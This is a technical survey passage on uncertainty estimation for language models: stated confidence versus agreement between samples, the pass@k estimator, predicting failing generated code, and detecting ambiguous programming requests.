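| Task | Stated, 8 | Agreement, 8 | Mix, 2 | Mix, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.594 | 0.668 | 0.654 | 0.681 |
| AIME | 0.817 | 0.900 | 0.895 | 0.941 |
| Physics | 0.786 | 0.794 | 0.823 | 0.838 |
| Engineering | 0.830 | 0.835 | 0.865 | 0.873 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.808 | 0.754 | 0.803 | 0.821 |

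Law is the clearest exception. The models got only about half of the law questions right, and their stated confidence was barely better than guessing, however many samples the system averaged. The prompt partly explains the poor result on AIME, where a simpler request for a number worked much better. On law, AIME and GPQA Diamond, the combined signal with two samples did slightly worse than the better single signal with eight.

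### Why the two signals complement each other

Combining stated confidence with agreement helps only if the two scores rank the questions differently. When a model repeats one wrong answer in every chain, agreement is 1, so only a low stated confidence can expose the error. Only agreement can expose errors when the chains give different answers but all end in "95%".

Del and colleagues measured how similarly the two scores ranked the questions. The rank correlation was lowest with two samples and in mathematics, where combining the scores also helped most, and it rose as they added samples. Some of that rise is expected, because averaging over more samples reduces noise in both scores, and noise lowers the measured correlation. Still, the gain from a second sample is evidence against the idea that one long chain already contains everything other samples would show. A chain may include several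 answers, but a second chain can start differently and include others.

Long reasoning seems to make agreement a less efficient measure of uncertainty. Del and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b at low and high reasoning effort and compared the results using the same number of tokens. At high effort, agreement performed markedly worse in mathematics, physics and psychology, while stated confidence performed about as well as at low effort. This is partly because one long chain uses as many tokens as several short ones, so fewer answers can be compared.

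Agreement can also be combined with token probabilities instead of self-report. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) did this with semantic entropy, using models that included GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. Depending on the dataset, 39% to 99% of the wrong answers came from questions on which semantic entropy was zero because all the samples had the same meaning. With GPT-5.4, semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.62 across seven datasets, while a score based on the token probabilities of the same samples did better on all seven, with AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.81. No method was best in every case, and most of the datasets had 200 questions or fewer.

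### Ordinary models and newer ones

Self-report is much less reliable in a small non-reasoning model. In *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, it stated an average confidence of 98.8% but got 65.1% right, and the AUROC was 0.548. The three reasoning models averaged 0.687 on the same dataset with one sample. On TriviaQA, the similarity among five samples from Llama had an AUROC of 0.793, compared with 0.700 for a single stated confidence. Agreement-type measures were therefore the better choice for that model, and reasoning probably explains part of the reverse result for reasoning models, though the models also differ in size and training.

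Hobelsberger and colleagues also tested a hybrid called CoCoA, which multiplies two kinds of doubt:

$$U = \big(-\log P(y \mid x)\big)\times\big(1-\text{average similarity of } y \text{ to the other samples}\big)$$

It had the best AUROC on two datasets, tied with plain likelihood on TriviaQA, and scored lower than plain likelihood on GSM8K (0.786 against 0.838). When a score is a product and all the samples repeat one wrong answer, the second factor is close to zero, so the whole score is too, even if the token probabilities are low. The equal mix is a sum, so low stated confidence still affects the score in that case.

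Tests on larger and newer models mostly show the same general pattern that Del and colleagues found. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, compared 24 methods on four models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. Averaging stated confidence over five samples raised its mean AUROC on open-ended questions from 0.722 to 0.808, while the best measure of spread reached 0.783. This comparison is inexact because averaging also changed which answer the system gave. For GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, a single stated confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.766 across three datasets, compared with 0.717 for semantic entropy from five samples. Among the more complex methods, hybrids did best, led by DINCO and SteerConf. SteerConf combines agreement between answers with the level and stability of stated confidence under several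 prompts.

Other results are less favourable to self-report. In mathematics, *When Words Fall Short* (2026) reports AUROCs for stated confidence of 0.638 for GPT-5 mini, 0.584 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.686 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. All three are below the 0.713 that the smaller open models averaged with one sample, although the problems were different.

Agreement between samples can also mislead in strong models. In an exploratory check on 48 GPQA questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* found that Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer in at least eight of ten samples on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. The cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on only 20% of its high-agreement answers. In the test mentioned earlier of gpt-4.1-mini, an ordinary model, on 50 GPQA questions, combining signals ranked the answers no better than agreement alone, though the ECE fell from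 0.30 to 0.13. These samples are too small for firm conclusions, and none of these studies repeats the two-sample comparison on a large reasoning model. The advice to draw two samples and combine the signals is therefore well supported for mid-sized models but only plausible for the largest.

### Multiple choice, calibration and ambiguity

All but two of the 17 tasks were multiple choice, which makes agreement easy to compute but may inflate it. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* shuffled the options of 48 questions and found that gpt-4.1's most common answer kept the same content in only 56% of cases, so some of its agreement came from a preference for a position in the list. Multiple choice can also help self-report, because models can check whether their answer is among the options, which they can't do with an open question. Yoon and colleagues noticed that ordinary models stated 95% confidence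 when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it wasn't and they had to pick the nearest one.

Del and colleagues tested only how well the scores rank answers, so a combined score of 0.75 does not mean a 75% chance of being right. More samples can also make calibration worse. When Wang and Zhang averaged GPT-5-mini's stated confidence over five samples on CoQA, its AUROC improved, but its calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.010 to 0.108. The model was right about 95% of the time, and a few stray samples pulled its average confidence too low.

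None of the 17 tasks was designed to test ambiguity, and Yoon and colleagues deliberately chose a set of search queries without ambiguous ones. The high stated confidence (0.9) and low agreement (0.6) in the Fallout example could come from an unclear question, if each chain used one meaning of "new" and answered confidently. They could also occur if the model lacked the release dates and overstated its confidence.

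## Pass rates and the prediction of failing code

When several answers to a question differ, someone usually has to look up which one is right, but a computer can check generated programs by running them. This makes a third measure possible, the pass rate, which is the share of generated programs that pass a task's tests. A test gives the program an input and compares its output with the expected output. A program normally has to pass every test to count as correct.

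### From the pass rate to pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ generated programs passes its tests. It suits a developer who can test several programs and needs only one that works. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced the usual way of estimating pass@k, along with HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Kulal and colleagues had used pass@k in 2019, but they generated only $k$ programs per problem, so their results varied a lot by chance. Generating more than $k$ programs gives a steadier estimate, so the 2021 study generated 200 per problem for values of $k$ up to 100.

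If each program passes independently with probability $p$, all $k$ fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. In practice $p$ is unknown, and the researcher knows only that $c$ of $n$ programs passed. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ of these programs, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of the choices contain only failures. The estimate is the share of choices with at least one passing program:

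$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

For a benchmark, researchers average this estimate over all the problems. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over repeated experiments. Any fixed choice of $k$ programs, such as the first $k$ that the model wrote, contains only failures with probability $(1-p)^k$. The fraction in the formula is the share of choices that contain only failures, so its average over repeated experiments is also $(1-p)^k$. This holds even though the choices overlap, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the terms depend on one another. Subtracting the fraction from 1 therefore gives an estimate whose average is pass@k.

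Suppose five of ten programs pass. Then pass@1 is 1 − 5/10 = 0.5, the same as the pass rate. For pass@3, 10 of the 120 possible choices of three programs contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 10/120 ≈ 0.917.

Putting the observed pass rate straight into $1-(1-p)^k$ gives an estimate that is too low on average. Here it gives 0.875, which is exactly right if $p$ really is 0.5. But the number of passes varies between experiments, and over all possible counts this shortcut averages about 0.838, while the unbiased estimate averages 0.875.

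Codex, the model in the 2021 study, solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems with one program per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. The best temperature also depends on $k$. For one smaller version of Codex, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because a higher temperature produces more varied programs, which are more likely to include one that works.

A high pass@100 is useful only to someone who can identify the working program. When a further-trained version of Codex generated 100 programs per problem, at least one passed the tests for 77.5% of the problems. Without tests, picking the program with the highest average log probability per token solved 44.5%, not much better than the 37.7% solved by generating a single program. Most new requests don't come with tests, so users need scores that predict which programs will fail.

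### Three tasks with different causes of failure

Tests also encode one reading of the request. Suppose a user asks for "the second-largest number in a list". For the list 5, 5, 3, the answer could be 5 (the second item in descending order) or 3 (the second-largest distinct value). If the tests expect 3, a program that returns 5 fails, although many users would accept it.

Three invented tasks, each with ten programs written by a model, show what the pass rate can leave out. Entropy is calculated the same way as for text, after grouping programs that behave alike.

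| Request | What the ten programs do | Pass rate | pass@3 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convert a number to Roman numerals | Five are right and five have unrelated bugs | 0.5 | 0.917 | 1.50 |
| Return the second-largest number | Five follow the tests' reading and five the other | 0.5 | 0.917 | 0.69 |
| Sort a list of file names | All ten sort alphabetically, but the tests expect "file2" before "file10" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

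The first two tasks have the same pass rate, but better programming would fix only the Roman numerals. For the second-largest number, the user has to say which value they want. The entropies differ because programs with unrelated bugs fall into separate groups, while the two readings of "second-largest" produce two large groups. A large group isn't a reliable sign of ambiguity, since five programs with the same bug would also form one.

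The file names are the hardest case to detect because every program behaves the same way, so only the tests reveal the mismatch. If the tests expected alphabetical order instead, the pass rate would rise from 0 to 1 with the same programs. A low pass rate therefore doesn't show whether the model programs badly or has understood the request differently. Researchers can look for the second cause by clarifying the request and measuring how much the pass rate rises.

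### Comparing programs without tests

Measuring the spread of programs requires a rule for which ones count as the same. Comparing their text works poorly because programmers can write the same function in many ways, and a tiny edit can break it. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) gives the example of changing "<" to "≤", which can make a correct program wrong while hardly affecting measures of similarity in meaning.

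*Showing LLM-Generated Code Selectively Based on Confidence of LLMs* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes HonestCoder, an early system that shows code only if the average similarity between a model's programs for the same request exceeds a threshold. In the study, the model wrote 20 programs for each request, and HonestCoder compared every pair by wording, syntax tree, the flow of data between variables, and a language model's internal representation of the code. On four small open models, its AUROC was 0.64 to 0.74 for Python and 0.65 to 0.72 for Java, compared with 0.52 to 0.59 for average token probability. The study counted a request as solved if any of five programs passed, so these figures don't show how well HonestCoder predicts whether a particular program works.

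Running the programs gives a more direct comparison. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike on every possible input, so researchers settle for a limited set of inputs. In *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026), two programs belong to the same group only if they produce identical outputs on the whole set. Nobody has to know the correct outputs. Here are four programs for the second-largest number, run on three lists:

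| Program | 3, 1, 2 | 5, 5, 3 | 4, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort and take the second-highest item | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Find the same item with a loop | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Delete duplicates, then sort | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Take the second item without sorting (a bug) | 1 | 5 | 9 |

The first two programs fall into one group even though their text differs. Without the list 5, 5, 3, the third program would join them and the two readings would look like one, so the quality of the grouping depends on the inputs.

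He, Sharma and David (2026), in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, also measure how much the groups differ. They compare the program that the user would see with the other samples:

$$U = \sum_{i \neq *} p_i\, d_{*,i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of programs in group $i$, and $d_{*,i}$ is the share of inputs on which that group's output differs from the displayed program's. (Crashes have their own weights.) Suppose six of ten programs behave like the displayed one, which sorts the items and takes the second-highest. Three delete duplicates, which changes the output on a third of the inputs, and one has the bug, which changes it on two thirds. The score is 0.3 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 2/3 ≈ 0.17.

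On LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems, this score predicted failure with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.84 for four models, including Claude Opus 4.5. HonestCoder's measure scored 0.65 to 0.74 on the same problems. The new method benefited from creating its inputs by altering those in the benchmark's own tests. When it generated them from scratch, its AUROC for GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.844 to 0.787. On BigCodeBench, whose tasks use many software libraries and often allow several valid outputs, the AUROC was 0.668 even after He and colleagues changed the grouping rule to suit such tasks.

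Running the code is sometimes impractical, for example when it needs a private database. *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) instead used a language model to judge whether two programs would give the same outputs for all valid inputs, grouped the programs judged equivalent, and calculated entropy over the groups. The table gives the range of AUROCs across five GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 models.

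| Score | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, with a language model comparing behaviour | 0.83–0.86 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.67–0.84 |
| Self-verification | 0.75–0.83 | 0.53–0.69 | 0.65–0.82 |
| Certainty at the least certain token | 0.77–0.80 | 0.63–0.67 | 0.62–0.71 |
| Stated confidence | 0.60–0.80 | 0.55–0.62 | 0.54–0.74 |

Ordinary semantic entropy mostly predicted failures at close to chance level in all three languages. Its entailment model, which works on sentences, can't tell programs apart by what they do, so it put nearly all of them in one group. The high Python scores come from LiveCodeBench, which mixes easy and hard problems. An uncertainty measure that detects only a problem's difficulty could probably do fairly well there.

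Disagreement between programs can even put a lower limit on the error rate. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, start from the fact that if two programs give different outputs for the same input, at least one must be wrong. The chance of a disagreement, which they call incoherence, is therefore at most twice the chance that a single program is wrong:

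$$P(\text{two programs disagree}) \le 2\,P(\text{one program is wrong})$$

Disagreement among ten programs per task revealed about two-thirds of the tasks on which a model made errors. Valentin and colleagues say that the method never raises a false alarm, a guarantee that depends on their assumption that each request has exactly one correct function. The two groups of programs for the second-largest number disagree on the input 5, 5, 3, but neither is wrong for a user who would accept either answer. The disagreement then comes from the ambiguous request, and the inequality no longer holds.

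### Confident programs that fail

Sampling and running many programs takes time, so a score taken from the model while it writes the code would be more convenient. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) tested whether such scores separate passing programs from failing ones. They used four open coding models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three Python benchmarks: HumanEval+ (164 tasks), MBPP+ (378 tasks) and BigCodeBench (1,140 tasks). HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are older benchmarks with additional tests.

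They calculated 17 scores from each model's output, based on token probabilities, differences among up to ten samples, and a language model judge's assessment. The table shows the highest AUROC among the 17 scores for each model, and the average token probability in BigCodeBench programs that passed and in those that failed.

| Model | Best AUROC, HumanEval+ | Best AUROC, MBPP+ | BigCodeBench pass rate | Token probability, passing | Token probability, failing |
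|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 0.670 | 0.598 | 6.5% | 0.943 | 0.956 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 0.632 | 0.696 | 20.6% | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| OpenCoder | 0.640 | 0.660 | 23.8% | 0.936 | 0.934 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.681 | 0.629 | 8.2% | 0.897 | 0.920 |

Even these figures overstate how useful the scores are, because a developer wouldn't know in advance which of the 17 to use, and the best one changed from case to case. Scores taken before the model had written any code were no better overall, although one reached 0.70 for CodeLlama on HumanEval+.

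On BigCodeBench, CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder assigned higher confidence to their failing programs than to their passing ones. When Rathnasuriya and Yang kept only the 10% of programs with the highest average token probability, none passed for either model. A random 10% would have included about seven passing programs for CodeLlama and nine for Qwen2.5-Coder. On MBPP+, the same filter raised CodeLlama's accuracy from 46% to 66% but left OpenCoder's at 71%. A filter that works for one model can therefore be useless or harmful for another.

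Two of their examples suggest why token probabilities miss these errors. In one, a program should have compared every pair of elements in a list but compared only neighbours. In the other, the task was to check whether a number is the difference of two squares, and OpenCoder checked whether it is the sum, although its prompt had told it to reply "I don't know" unless it was more than 95% confident. Each line of such a program can be ordinary code, so the model can give every token a high probability. *Code-MUE* (2026) describes this as a gap between confidence in local choices of syntax and confidence in the whole solution. Two examples can't show how common each type of error is, and the study they come from doesn't classify the rest.

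Rathnasuriya and Yang also tried several remedies, including rescaling the scores to match the observed pass rates more closely. On MBPP+, rescaling cut the mean squared error of CodeLlama's average token probability, as a forecast of success, from 0.459 to 0.248. But a forecast that gives every program the overall pass rate does almost exactly as well, so the rescaled score still gave almost no information about individual programs.

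Instruction tuning made two models more confident in failing programs. For OpenCoder on MBPP+, the average token probability of these programs rose from 0.869 to 0.922, while the AUROC stayed near 0.5. DeepSeek-Coder also became more confident in its failures, but its AUROC improved from 0.44 to 0.57. Greater confidence in failing programs therefore doesn't necessarily make confidence worse at ranking passing programs above failing ones.

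More attempts helped, but even after 50 programs per task on MBPP+, about 90 tasks remained unsolved for CodeLlama and roughly 45 to 57 for the other models. Most tasks were either solved reliably or never solved. Some of the unsolved tasks may resemble the file names example, with a model repeatedly following an interpretation of the task that fails the tests, but the pass counts can't show this.

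None of the 17 scores compares programs by running them, so these results don't contradict the better figures for behavioural comparison. They do show that, at least in models of this size, a model's fluency in writing code is a poor substitute for that comparison. Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, found a similar contrast with an older GPT-3.5 model. They grouped programs by symbolic execution, which uses symbols in place of specific inputs to search for cases where two programs differ. On easy problems, uncertainty calculated from these groups correlated at −0.56 with the share of tests passed, compared with 0.17 for the probability of the program's text.

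### Trying again when the model is unsure

A weak score could still be useful for deciding when a system should try again. In *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) tested this on three coding models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. They trained a small classifier to predict high semantic entropy from a model's internal states. If the classifier flagged a program, the system generated new ones until the classifier's score fell below a threshold, with at most five attempts. For comparison, another version ran the tests and tried again until a program passed, with the same limit.

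| Model and benchmark | One greedy program | Retry when uncertain | Retry until tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, HumanEval | 39% | 29% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, HumanEval | 81% | 77% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, HumanEval | 61% | 58% | 87% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, BigCodeBench | 27% | 24% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, BigCodeBench | 30% | 26% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, BigCodeBench | 18% | 24% | 38% |

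Retrying when uncertain lowered accuracy in five of the six cases. The HumanEval comparison used only 31 problems, so two of its three drops were of one problem each. BigCodeBench, with 155 tasks, gives somewhat stronger evidence, although one of the three models improved there. The method may have failed because it replaced greedy programs with random draws, which are often worse, so even accurate warnings might not have helped much.

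The other version stopped when a program passed the tests, and those same tests determined its accuracy. Its accuracy was therefore close to pass@5, which can hardly be lower than the result of one attempt, so its success is less surprising than it looks. The gains show how useful good tests are, but not what a developer should do without them.

The same problem affects the score that Rakasi and colleagues call P(True). They use the name for the pass rate of several sampled programs, not for self-verification, in which the model judges its own answer. Its correlations with correctness were 0.84, 0.78 and 0.30 for the three models, far above those of most of the other scores. But P(True) already uses the tests, so it can't predict failure for a request that has none.

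Rathnasuriya and Yang propose that a system choose its response according to the source of the risk. It would ask the developer about an unclear request, look up missing information, and test a doubtful implementation. This is sensible, since retrying the file names task would probably produce another alphabetical sort. But they tested their scores only on whether programs failed, so their results don't show that a system could use any of the scores to choose a response.

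## Unclear programming requests: does varied code reveal them?

A system that asks developers about unclear requests must first identify the unclear ones. Varied code is an obvious but imperfect clue, since bugs also cause variation and the model may misread an unclear request the same way in every sample. To measure how reliable this clue is, researchers need requests whose clarity they know by some other means. They have either labelled existing requests by hand or made clear requests unclear.

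### Ambiguity as avoidable error

İnan, Sicilia and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying & Interactively Refining Ambiguous User Goals for Data Visualization Code Generation*, labelled requests for charts. They treat programming as a conversation between a director, who has a goal in mind, and a coder, who sees only the director's words. Let $I$ be the goal, $U$ the request, and $C(U)$ the distribution of programs that the coder might write in response. $E$ is the error, such as the share of programs that fail the tests. The ambiguity of a request is then the error that better wording would remove:

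$$E(I, C(U)) - E(I, C(U^*)), \qquad U^* = \arg\min_{U' \in \Upsilon} E(I, C(U'))$$

$U^*$ is the wording that gives the coder the lowest error, chosen from a set $\Upsilon$ of reasonable requests. Any error that remains with $U^*$ comes from the coder's own limits.

The table applies this to the three invented tasks from the previous section, with invented pass rates for the best rewrite.

| Request | Pass rate | Best rewrite | New pass rate | Ambiguity |
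|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convert a number to Roman numerals | 0.5 | Explains how to write 4, 9, 40 and so on | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Return the second-largest number | 0.5 | Asks for the second-largest distinct value | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sort a list of file names | 0 | Asks for "file2" before "file10" | 1 | 1 |

The definition works well for the file-name request. Measures of spread can't detect that this request is unclear, but its ambiguity under the definition is 1 because better wording fixes every program.

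The formula works badly for the Roman numerals request. The request is clear, but explaining the numerals makes up for the coder's ignorance, and the formula counts the improvement as ambiguity. İnan and colleagues suggest that $\Upsilon$ could contain every grammatical English request, which would allow a rewrite that spells out the program line by line. A narrower set would help, but someone would have to decide where clarifying the goal ends and explaining the solution begins.

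The result also depends on luck. The file names request would have an ambiguity of 0 if the coder had happened to choose the interpretation that passes the tests.

### Measures for plotting requests

İnan and colleagues proposed several scores. One of them, sampling diversity, counts the distinct programs among the samples, as Cole and colleagues counted distinct answers, except that a high count here means more doubt. To compare two programs, İnan and colleagues convert each into a syntax tree, which represents the code's structure, and look for function calls and settings that appear in only one of them. This comparison suits plotting code because most of the important lines call a plotting library. It needs no test inputs, but it can count two programs as different even if they draw the same picture.

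Repeated parameter counting measures how many calls and settings stay the same across the sampled programs, and treats a low number as a sign that the request is ambiguous.

The pass-rate gap, which the paper calls the optimal result gap, directly estimates how much the best wording of a request would raise its pass rate. Nobody knows the best wording, so a language model rewrites the request after seeing the reference code, the intended chart or the tests. The gap is the pass rate under the rewrite minus the original pass rate. A researcher can compute this for a benchmark, but a coding assistant can't for a new request because it doesn't have the answer.

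The remaining scores rely on the model's own judgment. In self-verification, described earlier, the model assesses the solution. For an ambiguity rating, it rates the request's ambiguity on a scale from 1 to 10. One version of the rating prompt also includes a taxonomy that describes the types of ambiguity to look for.

### Scores against human labels

The test requests were 155 plotting questions from DS-1000, a collection of data science problems taken from the programming forum Stack Overflow. DS-1000's creators intended the problems to be unambiguous, but İnan and colleagues labelled 57% of the plotting questions ambiguous.

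| Type of ambiguity | Share of ambiguous questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | 73.8% | Asks for "enough" space between the axes |
| Semantic ambiguity | 23.8% | Asks for a "regular matplotlib style plot" |
| Presupposition | 11.9% | Asks to keep a plot blue, assuming that the coder knows blue is the default |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some questions have several types. Labellers' agreement on 25 of the questions had a Cohen's kappa of 0.587, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If people disagree this often about which requests are ambiguous, no score can match the labels very closely. The underspecification category also includes requests for a heatmap that two functions could draw. A user may not care which function the program calls, so some of these questions may have several valid answers.

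The next table shows how well each score, computed mainly with GPT-4o, predicted the labels.

| Score | Semantic | Underspecification | Presupposition | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating with taxonomy | 0.585 | 0.530 | 0.622 | 0.579 |
| Rating without taxonomy | 0.655 | 0.453 | 0.447 | 0.518 |
| Pass-rate gap, rewrite from tests | 0.561 | 0.494 | 0.445 | 0.500 |
| Pass-rate gap, rewrite from chart | 0.597 | 0.450 | 0.451 | 0.499 |
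| Pass-rate gap, rewrite from code | 0.527 | 0.495 | 0.326 | 0.449 |
| Constant calls and settings | 0.450 | 0.412 | 0.466 | 0.443 |
| Self-verification | 0.380 | 0.399 | 0.493 | 0.424 |

Most of the averages are at or below chance. İnan and colleagues conclude that their scores match human labels better than uncertainty baselines do, but the only such baseline in the comparison is self-verification. An AUROC below 0.5 means the ranking tends to be reversed. Flipping the self-verification ranking would give an average of 0.576, practically the same as the best score.

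The figures are hard to interpret for two reasons. Only about ten questions had the presupposition label, and with so few, a random score would typically miss 0.5 by about 0.09 in either direction, so the 0.622 for that type could be luck. Each type also has its own AUROC, so questions with another type of ambiguity presumably count as negatives. If they do, a perfect detector of ambiguity in general would average only about 0.78. That makes 0.579 look slightly better, though it is still much closer to 0.5 than to 0.78. Underspecification, the most common type, was also the one that no score predicted with an AUROC above 0.530.

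İnan and colleagues describe sampling diversity as a baseline but don't report its AUROC, the most important result for judging whether varied code reveals unclear requests. The closest substitute is the count of constant calls and settings, which also depends on differences among samples and had an average AUROC of 0.443. This suggests that sampling diversity may also perform poorly, but doesn't establish it, because the two scores can rank requests differently.

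The weak results for the pass-rate gap are more surprising, since the gap comes straight from the definition. The rewrites are probably part of the reason. GPT-4o passed 68.4% of the time with the original requests, 87.7% with rewrites based on the reference code, 81.3% with rewrites based on the tests, and the same 68.4% with rewrites based on the chart. A chart shows what the user wants but not how to program it, whereas the reference code shows both. The 19-point gain from the code-based rewrites may therefore come partly from leaked solutions, such as the name of the right function, as well as from clarification. A gap inflated in this way would be large for difficult requests as well as for unclear ones.

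### A red band on a chart

One DS-1000 request reads "highlight in red the x range 2 to 4". GPT-4o's programs gave the red band different opacities, for example 0.3 in one and 0.5 in another. At first, 20 of 30 programs passed, a pass@1 of 0.667.

İnan and colleagues then simulated a conversation in which GPT-4o played both the director and the coder. The coder saw the differing programs and pointed out that one band would be more prominent than the other. The director, who could see the intended chart, asked for a fully opaque band. After this exchange, 29 of 30 programs passed (0.967). Here the variation helped because it gave the coder something specific to ask about.

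The same request also shows how much the style of conversation matters. İnan and colleagues tested three styles for the coder. A cooperative coder tries to reach the solution quickly, a "discoursive" coder ties each reply to the previous turn, and an inquisitive coder looks for a question implied by the instruction. In all three conversations the director supplied the missing detail, that the band should be fully opaque. The pass rate was 0.967 with the cooperative coder and 1.0 with the discoursive one, but only 0.167 with the inquisitive one, which was lower than with no conversation.

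Transparency also may not have caused the original failures. Both programs the coder discussed drew a transparent band, yet two thirds of all samples passed, so the tests may not check opacity. A visible difference between programs can reflect a real ambiguity in the request without causing some of them to fail.

Across all the questions, cooperative conversations raised GPT-4o's pass@1 from 68.4% to 79.4% when the director had the reference code, and to 75.2% when it had only the chart. Inquisitive conversations lowered it to 66.3% and 64.6%, respectively. Conversations generally helped more on questions labelled ambiguous than on other questions. This suggests that the labels reflect something about the requests, even though the automatic scores mostly didn't predict the labels.

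An additional experiment with a smaller code model, CodeLlama, measured sampling diversity. It was 0.58 to 0.64 after the two more effective conversation styles and about 0.71 after the inquisitive style, which also had the lowest pass rates. Diversity without conversation was 0.74, but that was for a different model, StarCoder2, so the comparison doesn't show how much clarification reduces diversity.

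### The same task in clear and unclear wording

A hard task can produce varied code even if its wording is perfectly clear, which makes it difficult to compare different requests. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, avoided this problem by comparing clear and unclear versions of the same task. Their benchmark, Orchid, has 1,304 Python tasks from HumanEval+ and BigCodeBench. Each task has an original version and four ambiguous ones, and all five share the same tests.

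They count a request as ambiguous only if it has two plausible interpretations that give different outputs for at least one input. Unlike the definition based on avoidable error, this one doesn't depend on which model writes the code. For example, one request is for a function that removes "duplicate occurrences" from a list. Given 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, the function could return 1, 3, 5 by dropping every number that appears more than once, or 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by keeping one copy of each.

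The four versions differ in where the ambiguity lies: in a single word, in the grammar, in the meaning of a phrase, or in a missing detail. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the new versions and was then prompted again to judge whether each was natural and had the intended type of ambiguity. If a version failed, the process repeated up to five times. People then checked and corrected all 1,312 versions of the first 328 tasks, which took more than 246 hours. They did not individually check the other 3,904 versions, and Yang and colleagues report the results for those separately.

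Six models each wrote five programs for every version. The newest, DeepSeek-R1, came out in January 2025. Pass@1 fell by an average of 7.2 percentage points, or about 16% of its original value. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025) found a larger fall, 25 to 30%, for ambiguous descriptions of HumanEval and MBPP tasks.

Yang and colleagues also measured how often programs conflict. For each pair of programs they compared the lists of tests that each one passed. The conflict rate is the share of pairs whose lists differ:

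$$\text{conflict rate} = \frac{\text{pairs that differ on at least one test}}{\binom{r}{2}}$$

With $r = 5$, the programs form ten pairs. If four programs pass the same tests and the fifth does not, four pairs conflict and the rate is 40%. Two programs that fail the same test with different wrong outputs don't conflict, so the rate can miss some disagreement. The table covers the checked tasks and shows the fall in pass@1 averaged over the four ambiguous versions.

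| Model and source of tasks | Pass@1, clear | Fall when unclear (points) | Conflict, clear | Conflict, unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-Coder, HumanEval+ | 69.2% | 5.6 | 5.7% | 22.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3, HumanEval+ | 81.2% | 6.2 | 6.8% | 17.5% |
| Claude-3.5, HumanEval+ | 76.7% | 12.7 | 16.8% | 21.2% |
| GPT-4, HumanEval+ | 72.7% | 7.8 | 14.1% | 28.3% |
| CodeLlama, HumanEval+ | 33.7% | 4.2 | 24.0% | 38.6% |
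| Qwen-2.5-Coder, BigCodeBench | 42.8% | 2.2 | 16.9% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3, BigCodeBench | 48.1% | 4.8 | 17.1% | 26.2% |
| Claude-3.5, BigCodeBench | 41.2% | 3.5 | 12.7% | 24.0% |
| GPT-4, BigCodeBench | 45.2% | 29.3 | 22.8% | 31.4% |
| CodeLlama, BigCodeBench | 6.2% | 1.2 | 50.1% | 47.6% |

Unclear wording raised the conflict rate in nine of the ten rows and roughly doubled it or more in several. This is good evidence that ambiguity makes code vary. Conflict between different models rose less, from 30.6% to 36.5% on HumanEval+ and from 51.0% to 57.3% on BigCodeBench, probably because models of unequal ability often produce conflicting code even for clear requests.

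The fall in pass rates is less convincing. On BigCodeBench, GPT-4's pass rate fell by 28 to 31 points for every type of ambiguity, while no other model's fell by more than about 10 points for any type. On HumanEval+, GPT-4's fell by at most 13 points. Such a large and uniform fall on BigCodeBench suggests that something besides the wording affected GPT-4's programs. Leaving GPT-4 out reduces the average fall from 7.2 points to about 4.2.

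### Why the paired comparison is easier

A coding assistant sees one version of a request and has no clear twin to compare it with. A score can rise reliably within each pair and still be poor at picking out unclear requests from a mixed list. Take three invented tasks of increasing difficulty:

| Task | Conflict, clear version | Conflict, unclear version |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5% | 15% |
| Medium | 20% | 30% |
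| Hard | 40% | 50% |

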